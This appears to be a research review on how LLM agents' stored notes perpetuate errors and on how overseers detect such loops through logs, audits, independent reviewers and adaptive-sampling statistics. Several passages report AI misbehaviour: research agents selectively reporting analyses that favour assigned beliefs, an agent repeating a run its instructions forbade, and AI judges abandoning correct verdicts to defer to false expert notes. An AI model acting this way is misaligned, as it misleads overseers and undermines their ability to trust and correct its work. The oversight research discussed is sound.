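Stored memory carries a mistake forward when an agent reads an incorrect old note at the start of a new task and acts on it as fact. Some mistakes last because the agent avoids the action that would correct them, so only a new observation can fix them. Others last because the agent keeps copying an old claim even though the correct information is available, and rereading that information may be enough to fix them.

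### Notes as flat conclusions

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so an agent built on one learns from experience by saving a written summary outside the model after a task. Before the next task, software finds the saved summaries most relevant to the new request and copies them into the prompt. The agent's actions on that task then become material for more summaries.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that calls an online service, gets several timeouts and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. The cause might have been a temporary limit on requests, but the note doesn't mention this. The agent avoids the service in later sessions, so it finds no evidence against the note, as happened with the maintenance database that an agent dismissed after one empty result.

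A stored conclusion such as "the service has failed" leaves out the details that would justify a test. Suppose a working service would save ten minutes and a failed call would waste one. Retrying then saves time on average if the chance of success is above 1 in 11. "The service has failed" suggests that the chance is zero, while "three timeouts within a minute on 3 March" suggests that it is much higher. Records that only describe what happened can also discourage an agent, since a history of dead-end searches made most of Xiao and Yu's agents less likely to switch to a productive line of search.

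### Keeping several explanations

Liao and colleagues' remedy, BeliefMem, stores several explanations for the same observation and gives each a probability. A language model estimates how strongly each new observation supports an explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an explanation has probability *p* and the new evidence has strength Δ, the updated probability is

new *p* = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

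Suppose that after the first timeout the memory holds two explanations, "the service has shut down" and "the service is only busy", each with confidence 0.7. A second timeout supports a shutdown with strength 0.6, which raises confidence in that explanation to 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. Confidence in "only busy" drops to 0.25 because the evidence supports a rival explanation. Three more timeouts of the same strength would raise confidence in a shutdown to 0.992, but the cap holds it at 0.99 so that the memory never records certainty.

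Liao and colleagues call these numbers confidence scores. They are not ordinary probabilities, because every new explanation starts between 0.7 and 0.9, so the scores of two rival explanations can add up to more than 1. The formula also counts each observation as independent evidence, so five timeouts in one brief outage weigh as much as five spread over a month.

One success would then reverse the order, raising "only busy" from 0.25 to 0.70 and lowering "shut down" from 0.99 to 0.25. Another timeout would reverse it again. Under these rules, the explanation supported by the latest evidence ranks higher, however much evidence came before. Liao and colleagues criticise flat notes for this kind of flipping. BeliefMem flips too, but the agent can still see the lower-ranked explanation.

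BeliefMem was tested on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The LoCoMo score, out of 100, measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Memory system | LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | LoCoMo, GPT-4o | ALFWorld tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 42.9 | 59% |
| Mem0 | 35.2 | 39.7 | 40% |
| A-MEM | 28.4 | 34.3 | 27% |
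| MemoryBank | 6.7 | 5.9 | 38% |
| ReadAgent | 9.2 | 10.0 | 54% |
| No memory | – | – | 22% |

The lead on LoCoMo may be smaller than it looks, because Mem0's developers reported a score of 41.0 with GPT-4o-mini. BeliefMem solved 60% of ALFWorld tasks with half the stored experience. Its success rate fell to 29% when it kept only the most likely conclusion, and to 52% when it kept all the conclusions but hid their probabilities. Most of the benefit there seems to come from keeping alternative conclusions.

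Neither benchmark tests self-reinforcing error directly. The researchers built the ALFWorld memory once, from expert runs, so the agent's own avoidance never affected its contents. The LoCoMo conversations were already complete, so the agent could not change them either.

A third experiment comes closer. Liao and colleagues started with 102 badly wrong conclusions in memory and added a random mix of correct and misleading observations over ten steps. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many conclusions as a flat memory did, in 4.75 steps on average. But the researchers supplied the observations, so the agent received evidence that it might never have gathered itself. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent would retry the service. BeliefMem has no rule that makes the agent retry. It shows the agent the alternatives and leaves the choice to the language model.

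### Old mistakes in new notes

Deleting a wrong note may not remove the mistake, because the agent can write the same error into a new note. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *reproduction* and distinguishes it from *propagation*, in which an old error affects later behaviour. Suppose an agent's memory contains a rule to search every cupboard before trying the microwave. The agent follows the rule, so the record of that run shows a long search of cupboards. When the agent later draws lessons from the record, it may write the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

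Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory using three language models and three benchmarks, which covered household tasks, online shopping and school science. Each agent added to its memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on other tasks.

| What the agent keeps | Average success on test tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
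| Rules and lessons drawn from them | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

The last design, Anti-Persistence, is the paper's remedy. For each task, the agent retrieves records of similar runs and either reads them directly or turns them into guidance that it discards after the task. This design did best in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

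A closer comparison changed only whether the agent kept its guidance. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. Discarding also did better in the other three comparisons, by 3 to 12 percentage points. Discarding prevents the agent from reusing a bad rule and also stops that rule from influencing later ones, so these results don't show how much of the harm came from each.

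The evidence for reproduction is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if success was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 percentage points. This pattern is consistent with reproduction, but difficult tasks could also produce it, because rules for hard tasks would have low success rates, and so would later rules drawn from those tasks.

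Anti-Persistence would not necessarily correct the agent's mistake in the database example. After months of web searches, its records would contain one failed database query and hundreds of web results, so fresh guidance would probably still recommend the web. The raw records would at least show that the case against the database rested on a single query. The system also tries different ways of using its records, choosing one at random 10% of the time, but this doesn't send the agent to a source it avoids.

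### How long wrong entries last

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors survive in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. In 133 cases they replaced a stored fact with a plausible wrong value, then let the assistant process the rest of the conversation. At the end, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory. The assistant answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% when the researchers had only reordered the sentences. It quoted the altered record as evidence in 97% of its wrong answers.

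The planted error raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image held the right answer, and by 10 points when one did. In two thirds of the failures caused by a wrong value, the assistant checked its memory and found no problem. Jiang and colleagues conclude that when an error is consistent throughout memory, the assistant probably needs a signal from outside memory to find it.

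A wrong entry can persist even when new observations directly contradict it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent that rewrites a summary of its progress after every step. The agent wrote that a metal pot contained an unknown substance and kept this claim through several updates, although the game's output showed each time that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared without being corrected. The agent did correct a mistake about its location, but that mistake later returned. The researchers chose this single run afterwards, so it shows that mistakes can persist in this way but not how often or for how long.

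In both studies, the system received the correct information regardless of what its memory contained. The errors therefore came from copying or misreading, and the system could have corrected them without exploring.

### Rereading and re-testing

If an agent has drawn the wrong lesson from a past run, the record of that run may reveal the mistake. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language-model judge traced 52% of them to a note the agent had followed. The note was wrong in 20% of all the failures, and in the rest the agent mostly misapplied a sound note or overlooked a better one.

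The WikiTrace system links every lesson to the run it came from and tells the agent to check that run if the lesson seems incomplete, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Among tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 4.5% with these links and 6.5% with the same lessons alone. But rereading an old run gives the agent no new observation. It would find the same empty result in the record of the first database query.

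Agents may also fail to check the source that matters. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave language models six inherited business notes and let them check the sources of two. According to one note, a discount had driven customers away and nobody should use it again. Any agent that checked this note would see a newer record withdrawing the finding.

The six models in the main experiment checked that note in only 20% of episodes. When the researcher replaced both the bad result and the prohibition with neutral statements, the models checked it in 67%. A warning that sounded settled seems to have discouraged them from testing it. In 77% of the episodes where the finding no longer held, they followed the outdated note. When they did check the note, they always used the correction.

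Making the agent use one of its two checks on this note raised correct decisions from 23% to 97%. This fix required knowing which note was out of date, but a general instruction to prefer checking notes that limit a possible action also worked. In a related test with three such notes, the instruction raised correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of the latest source record had no clear effect.

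In Nakayashiki's experiment someone had already recorded the correction. Where nobody has, the agent or its overseer has to make a new observation, and several proposed safeguards don't prompt one:

- *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a filter that drops a fact once a newer one has replaced it, so somebody must have recorded the newer fact.
- *GLOVE* (2026) treats memories as hypotheses and repeats an action when its result differs from the stored one. An agent that avoids the action never sees a different result.

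A better fit is *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), in which a separate curator maintains the notes. The curator has read-only tools and is instructed to look for counterexamples and unexamined parts of the environment when it doubts a note. It could query the maintenance database even if the main agent never would, but only if it doubted the note.

An *expiry date* lets the agent try again without first doubting its note, because the note lapses after a set time. Suppose the agent's note to avoid the database expires after 20 questions. If the agent still abandons the database after any single failure, it makes five queries on average, the last of which fails, then returns to web search for another 20 questions. It answers 56% of questions, compared with 50% from web search alone and 80% from the database alone. The expiry date would help much more if the agent kept a running count of successes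 and failures in the note, because one failure after several successes would barely lower its estimate of the database's success rate.

If the database were useless, the expiry date would waste one query in 21. Re-testing can waste far more when each test takes a lot of time or computing power. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a research agent repeated a training run of 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instructions included a warning that this had failed and should not be tried again. The agent justified such repeats by arguing that the context was different this time.

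### The cost of forgetting

Deleting doubtful notes also deletes some true ones. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested a system that labels stored facts as current or outdated and drops those labeled outdated before answering. Compared with keeping everything, this raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points when the labels were perfect, but lowered it by about 18 points with the least reliable labels tested.

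Losing a true fact did more harm than keeping an outdated one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, deleting facts labeled outdated still helped by 11 points when 40% of the relevant labels wrongly marked outdated facts as current. When the same share wrongly marked current facts as outdated, the benefit disappeared. Keeping every fact and attaching the labels could also do harm. When 61% of the labels were correct, GPT-4o-mini did 12 points worse than it did with the same facts unlabeled.

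An agent also can't safely delete whatever notes it was using when it failed. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) found that pruning memory usually helped, but in one long conversation the system removed 43% of its notes and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. The system treated notes involved in a failure as its cause, but the failures happened because the questions were hard.

Correct skills can help an agent more than incorrect ones hurt it. Wang and colleagues gave an agent 30 tasks involving everyday apps, and it solved 23% with no written skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. Discarding all the skills would have avoided the 3-point loss but given up the 17-point gain. Screening for good skills has had mixed results, though. When GPT-5.5 screened new skills before an agent stored them, success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46%, but adding the screened skills to Anti-Persistence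 lowered its success from 56% to 44%.

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that many systems avoid deletion when storage is cheap, because aggressive pruning can erase rare but essential knowledge. It also describes systems that keep the notes an agent retrieves most often and discard the rest. An agent in a self-confirming loop reads "the database is useless" before every question and leaves any notes on how to query the database unused, so these systems would keep the mistaken note and discard the others.

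## How can an overseer detect a loop that the agent cannot see?

An overseer can detect a self-confirming loop by checking what the agent has not observed, or by collecting data that the agent did not choose. The agent's accuracy and confidence do not rule out a loop, because its predictions come true inside one. For example, the agent that avoids the maintenance database is right that web search answers about half of the questions.

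*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a good record on familiar data doesn't establish that a model is reliable on other data. A model that predicts the size of droplets made in tiny fluid channels gave ranges that should have contained the true size 90% of the time. They did so for 91% of held-out cases from the model's own dataset, but for only 55% of cases from other publications. No statistic that Zhang calculated without new measurements could certify individual designs.

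### Logs of what the agent rejected

A useful log lists the options the agent considered at each decision, the probability of sampling each option, and the option it chose. In the database example, such a log would immediately show that the agent was avoiding an option, but not whether avoiding it was a mistake.

An overseer can estimate a language model agent's sampling probabilities by restoring its context at one decision and rerunning that decision many times. If the agent chooses web search in all 100 reruns, its probability of choosing the database is probably below 3%, because an option with a 3% chance would turn up at least once in 95% of such tests.

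Logs are especially useful for exposing selective reporting. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents on both sides had the same data and instruction to analyse it rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, could see its earlier results, and then reported one of the 100.

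In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap widened as each side tried more of the analyses that favoured its belief, and again when the agents chose what to report. An AI review for major errors still passed 86% of the reported analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of each reported analysis, but not the other 99.

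Miao and colleagues use the logs to calculate an *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among all the acceptable analyses that agents tried:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If only 2 of 200 analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 2%. Among human research teams' analyses of the immigration question, 13.5% had an *m* below 5%, although only 5% would if the reported analyses were typical. But the comparison includes only analyses that the agents thought of, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried.

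Overseers often don't have such logs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Longer records also don't guarantee better reviews. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), two AI reviewers had to write down the total cost of any alternative they recommended. Over 288 tasks, one reviewer found the best solution 34 times with this requirement and 24 times without it, while the other found it 17 times with the requirement and 23 times without it.

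### Coverage maps

A coverage map lists everything the agent could have observed and marks what it did observe, so it can reveal options that never appeared in the agent's log. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures coverage using a list of facts that a competent explorer should discover in an environment, such as which places are reachable and which objects work. The score is the share of those facts that the agent discovered.

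The database agent would do well on a simple version of this score, because it queried both sources once. A map for detecting loops therefore needs to record how many times the agent visited each option and on what dates. Ideally, it would also record the different ways the agent tried each option, since an agent might query a people-search service fifty times for "vice_president" and never try "vp".

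The list should also come from somewhere other than the agent. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude agents independently analysed the same stock-market data. They disagreed widely, but no agent proposed certain analytical choices that human researchers do. An overseer who built the list by pooling all 150 logs would have missed those choices too.

### Audit samples

An *audit sample* is a set of observations that an overseer chooses at random, independently of the agent's beliefs. Unlike logs and maps, it can show whether the agent is wrong to avoid an option.

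The US tax authority has long kept its random audits separate from those aimed at returns that look suspicious, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022). It uses the targeted audits to collect unpaid tax, and the random ones to estimate how much tax people fail to pay overall and to find new kinds of non-compliance. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers.

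Small audit samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose a method that the agent avoids really works 60% of the time. After *n* random trials, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

With 24 trials of a neglected method, the margin of error is 0.196, so the overseer learns only that the success rate is probably between 40% and 80%. If the overseer audits one decision in 100 and every audit tests this method, 24 trials take about 2,400 decisions. If the audits are spread evenly over ten neglected methods, 24 trials of each take about 24,000 decisions.

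Even then, the overseer couldn't tell whether the neglected method was better than a favourite that works 50% of the time. The overseer would need about 200 trials, or 20,000 decisions at the same audit rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Extreme beliefs take far fewer queries to check. The agent wrote in its note that the database is useless, so one successful query refutes it. Since the database can answer 80% of questions, two random queries have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. At one audit query per 100 questions, those two queries take 200 questions. After one success, the overseer could tell the agent to stop treating the note as settled, though learning how good the database is would take more queries.

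Random audits easily miss rare problems. If a neglected option matters in only 1% of decisions, an overseer who audits one decision in 100 will see such a case about once in every 10,000 decisions. It helps to audit a larger share of the decisions where the agent is least likely to try an option, provided the overseer records how much larger that share is.

### A second agent with a different belief

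An overseer can also start a second agent without the first one's notes. This works well if the first agent's mistake came from bad luck. A fresh agent has an 80% chance of getting an answer from its first database query, so the chance that five fresh agents all fail on their first query is 0.03%.

Restarting the agent to check a result works badly if the mistake comes from the model itself. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions ten times each. All ten runs were right on 64 questions and all ten were wrong on 23. An overseer who trusted any answer that restarts kept producing would have accepted many wrong ones.

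Switching to a different model may not help enough. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar ideas when asked for scientific hypotheses.

Starting the second agent from an opposing belief is a stronger test, because it changes where the agent looks. In the database case, its note could say that the database is the best source. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, such instructions sent agents in different directions, but an overseer can't tell from their disagreement which agent is right. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare, the opposing agents still reached different conclusions, although the gap was smaller.

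Agents can also disagree about the same evidence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents drew different conclusions from identical numbers depending on what the numbers were said to describe, and the differences followed the agents' prior beliefs. The overseer should therefore compare the two agents' observations as well as their conclusions. If only one has results from the database, the overseer knows what to check next.

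### Reports from outside

A reporting channel brings in results no matter where the agent looks, as residents' crime reports did in the patrol model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how much such a channel helps coding agents. Ten agents each worked through 280 chains of 20 programming requests, building each change on the code they had already written. They could write and run their own tests, but these often shared the code's mistakes and so missed them. On average, the agents finished with fully working code in 51% of chains.

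In a second condition, the agent received an outside message after each failed request, telling it only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair its work. The share of working chains rose to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the gain came from the new information. More detail helped further. For two of the agents, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that verification had failed.

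The extra repairs raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke by 3 to 9 percentage points. False alarms did less harm. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

These messages came from hidden tests that covered every request, but few real feedback channels cover so much. Staff who use the maintenance assistant could click a button to flag unhelpful answers. The overseer would then learn that half of the answers fail, but not that the database would have done better. Only a report from someone who knew the answer was in the database would reveal the mistake. Reporting can also be uneven, as it was among crime victims in Bogotá.

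### Registering tests in advance

*Preregistration* means recording a hypothesis, the planned test and the criteria for judging it before seeing the result. An agent's record should be stored where the agent can't edit it. The overseer can then see whether the agent dropped a test or changed its criteria afterwards.

Preregistration can also expose a loop before the agent collects any data. If the agent registers the claim that the database is useless and plans only web searches, the overseer can see that no result could prove the claim wrong. A better plan would be to send five randomly chosen past questions to the database and discard the note if the database answers at least two. But preregistration doesn't reveal hypotheses that never occurred to the agent or make a weak test stronger.

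Most work on preregistration and AI agents consists of proposals. Bisht and colleagues call for a central repository for all AI-generated hypotheses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for researchers who run experiments on agents, not for agents that run experiments.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a version of preregistration meant to prevent *p-hacking*, or trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Researchers fix their procedure using current models, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This reduced p-hacking in the experiments. Four of the six later models could still produce the desired result with at least one setup, so preregistration worked by keeping researchers from searching for that setup. The study didn't test whether preregistration gets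 an agent to look where it expects to find nothing.

### When the reviewer is also an AI

Overseers increasingly use AI judges to check other agents' work, and some of these judges use tools to gather evidence themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) found that judges with tools lean towards a verdict that someone suggests to them, even though gathering their own evidence should make them harder to mislead.

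Four AI judges each assessed about 980 completed tasks from five collections, including software repairs, database changes and web research. They could read the full record of the agent's work and inspect the result, for instance by running code or querying the database. Each judge assessed every task three times, and the majority decided its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process but told each judge, in one added sentence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Automatic checks supplied the correct answers.

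The last column of the table shows accuracy when the judge saw a false note on every task it had originally judged correctly, and no note on the others.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% |
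| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge when it saw no note, but false notes made it the least accurate. The expert's note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average across judges and collections. A note whose writer admitted to having only skimmed the work still overturned 11%.

When the judges failed, they usually had the evidence they needed. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' overturned verdicts, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words and then gave the opposite verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly, then failed the work, saying "I defer to the expert's judgment". The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated longer, though this may be because harder cases take longer and are easier to overturn.

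Some deference to a confident expert is reasonable, and the notes also led Sonnet 4.6 to change 81 wrong verdicts to right ones, slightly more than the 78 right ones it changed to wrong. But a second opinion doesn't help an overseer if the judge just repeats the first. When warned not to rely on earlier reviews, Sonnet 4.6 overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18% (averaged across the collections), but it also corrected only 12% of mistakes instead of 30%.

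A safer approach is to withhold earlier verdicts, including the agent's own conclusion, until the judge has recorded its verdict. If the overseer needs to mention a suspected problem, the wording can affect the judge's answer. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a piece of work contained. It marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked when it was told in a note that certain errors were present, compared with 22% to 24% when it was asked to check for them.

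Withholding the verdict helps little if the reviewer sees only the evidence that the agent gathered. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points out that research agents can control the experiments, the scoring and the report, so adding more judges doesn't make the evidence independent. A reviewer who reads only the web results will agree with the database agent, and one who repeats the agent's searches may also miss the counter-evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, for example, a wrong name in the query hid it. The overseer should give the reviewer the original question and separate access to the sources.

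Reviewers that share the agent's model are also likely to share its errors. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open-weight models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, using reviewers from different families instead of the same one would lower the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36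 but cutting each reviewer's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%. In the paper's data, mixing families lowered the share only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgements it didn't lower it at all.

An overseer can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each reviewer about a claim and its opposite. If two reviewers each accept both statements, they share an error. In three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. Contradictions alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% of them were false. But this check only catches reviewers that contradict themselves, so one that accepts "the database is useless" and rejects the opposite will pass even if the claim is false.

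More capable reviewers have also done badly without a reliable outside check. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

### Warning signs in the agent's behaviour

Audits and independent reviews cost money, so researchers have looked for warning signs that an overseer could calculate from the agent's behaviour.

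**The agent mostly runs tests that it expects to confirm its hypothesis.** This sign has some of the best evidence, though that evidence comes from games. In the rule-discovery games of *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), as in Jhaveri and colleagues' number game, models that mostly proposed examples fitting their current guess were less likely to succeed. But *FALSIFYBENCH* was set up so that such tests would rarely expose a wrong guess, and that is not always the case elsewhere. An overseer should also count the tests that could have gone against the hypothesis, rather than the results that confirmed it, because a true hypothesis also produces mostly confirming results.

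An overseer can check whether an agent's queries are becoming less diverse. An agent that keeps searching for the same thing may be stuck, but repetition is also normal. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 search records from one research agent. All ten documents returned by the first search were new, compared with 6.6 in the third search and an average of 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. An alarm triggered whenever fewer than half of the results were new would therefore go off in a typical long run. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that systems that changed their queries more between searches were more accurate, but this comparison between systems doesn't show that a drop in diversity during one run signals a mistake.

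Even when an overseer correctly detects a loop, it may be too late to help. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that agents tend to find useful evidence early or not at all. In *Harness-Search* (2026), an auditing step can send an agent back to search when evidence seems to be missing. In 1,667 cases where relevant documents were in fact missing, further searching found at least one of them only 21% of the time.

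Mehta and Datta compared the internal states of repeated runs partway through a task. From three partial runs, they could predict fairly well whether the agent's behaviour would vary between runs. But the internal states were about as similar on questions that the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right, so an overseer can use this similarity to tell whether the agent is consistent, but not whether it is wrong.

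**Repetition and misplaced confidence.** *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents monitor themselves for repeated actions and for confidence that doesn't match their results. It is a position paper and doesn't test the idea. The confidence check would miss the database loop, where the agent's confidence in web search is accurate.

**Signs of shared error.** Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. On the kind of data it was trained on, false claims made up 31% to 48% of the tenth it ranked most suspicious, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On unfamiliar datasets, it was only moderately better than chance. It also requires access to the models' internal activity.

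A warning sign can help an overseer decide which claims to check first, but it shouldn't replace the random sample. Suppose an overseer can check 100 claims, and that 40% of the flagged claims are false, compared with 10% of all claims. Checking only flagged claims would find about 40 errors. Checking 80 flagged claims and 20 random ones would find about 34, but the random ones can also reveal mistakes that the warning sign misses.

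## How can conclusions be drawn safely from data an agent chose to collect?

Conclusions from data an agent chose to collect can be safe if the analysis accounts for how the agent made its choices. An analyst can give more weight to results the agent was less likely to collect, use confidence intervals that stay valid no matter when the agent stops collecting data, or rerun the agent's selection rule in simulation. But no analysis can supply results for an option the agent never tried.

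### Weighting by the inverse of the sampling probability

Suppose two districts each have a 0.2 chance of a discoverable crime per day, and each day an officer visits A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Over 100 days, the officer records about 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. *Inverse-probability weighting*, the usual alternative to dropping patrol records, divides each record by the probability of the visit that produced it. This gives 18/0.9 = 20 crimes in A and 2/0.1 = 20 in B, so the estimates for the two districts are correctly equal.

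The price is a less precise estimate for B, where each recorded crime now counts as ten. If a district has a crime rate of λ and the officer visits it with probability *p* on each of *n* days, the standard error of its estimated rate is

√((λ/*p* − λ²) / *n*)

The standard error is about 0.04 for A and 0.14 for B, so we learn little about B from an estimate of 0.2. If the officer visited B with probability 0.001, the standard error would be 1.4, seven times the rate. If the probability were zero, there would be no records to weight and the formula would divide by zero.

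If the probabilities never change, dividing crimes by visits works just as well, with a standard error of about 0.13 for B. Weighting becomes useful when the probabilities respond to earlier results. The maintenance database answers 80% of questions. Suppose an agent queries it on the first question, then on the second with probability 0.9 if the first query worked and 0.1 if it failed. The ordinary success rate averages 73.6% over many such agents. The weighted estimate averages exactly 80%, because the analyst divides by the number of questions, which is fixed, rather than the number of queries, which depends on the results.

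A single weighted estimate can still be absurd. If the first query fails and the agent happens to try again and succeeds, that success counts ten times, and the estimated success rate is (0 + 10)/2, or 500%.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. It contains the true value in 95% of repetitions if the estimate's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread equal to the standard error. Adaptive sampling can shift the centre of this distribution, as Nie and colleagues' theorem on low averages implies, and can also change its shape.

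Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) give a mild example in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*. Two options have the same average payoff of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. An experimenter chooses between them by coin toss for the first half of the trial. After that, 90% of the time, the experimenter picks whichever option is ahead. With 10,000 steps, each option's ordinary average is about 0.0027 too low, which is 15% to 22% of its standard error. A longer trial would not reduce that percentage, because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate.

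Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias, but the precision of an option's estimate then depends on whether that option happened to be ahead halfway through the experiment. If it was behind, the experimenter sampled it only 10% of the time afterwards, and the large weights roughly double its standard error. Across many repeats of the experiment, the errors therefore follow a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one rather than a bell curve.

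| Estimate after 10,000 steps | Standard error if ahead at half-time | Standard error if behind | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.0120 | 0.0183 | Too low on average |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.0125 | 0.0245 | Errors don't follow a bell curve |
| Adaptive weighting | 0.0121 | 0.0195 | Neither, in a long trial |

### Adaptive weighting

The last row of the table is Hadad and colleagues' remedy. The analyst first gives every step a score for the option of interest:

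score = *m* + (result − *m*)/*e* if the agent chose the option, and *m* if it didn't

Here *e* is the sampling probability at that step, and *m* is a guess at the option's average payoff from earlier data. The scores are right on average even if the guess is bad, but a good guess makes them less variable. The estimate is then a weighted average of the scores,

Σ *h* × score / Σ *h*

where *h* is a second weight for each step. The simplest choice is *h* = √*e*. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/*e*, so multiplying the score by √*e* gives every step about the same variance. The total no longer depends on who was ahead at half-time, and the error divided by its estimated standard error follows a bell curve in a long trial.

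The method needs several things:

- The analyst must know the sampling probability at every step, and it must be above zero.
- The probability may fall over time, but more slowly than 1/*t*, where *t* is the step number.
- Each option's payoffs must keep the same distribution throughout.
- The length of the trial must not depend on the results.

Hadad and colleagues compared several types of confidence interval in simulated experiments that used a form of Thompson sampling, with a minimum sampling probability, to choose among three options for up to 100,000 steps. When the options were equal or nearly equal, ordinary intervals contained the true value far too rarely. Intervals built with adaptive weights contained it about as often as they should, even where the worst option had only about 50 results.

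In a later simulation, from *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), the agent also saw some information about each case before choosing. Weighted 95% intervals contained the true value in 93% to 95% of runs when the agent's rule kept sampling probabilities well above zero. When exploration faded over time, that share was slightly too low in two of the five test environments. Weighting doesn't always work this well. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) reports a simulation in which two earlier weighting methods needed many more samples to reach the intended share, and never reached it under Thompson sampling. A newer estimator did reach it, but one version produced notably wider intervals.

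### Ties between the best options

Ordinary confidence intervals can become valid again if the agent's behaviour settles. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves that this happens for every option under a common form of Thompson sampling, except when two or more options tie for best. In a tie, the share of tries each tied option gets stays random, however long the run.

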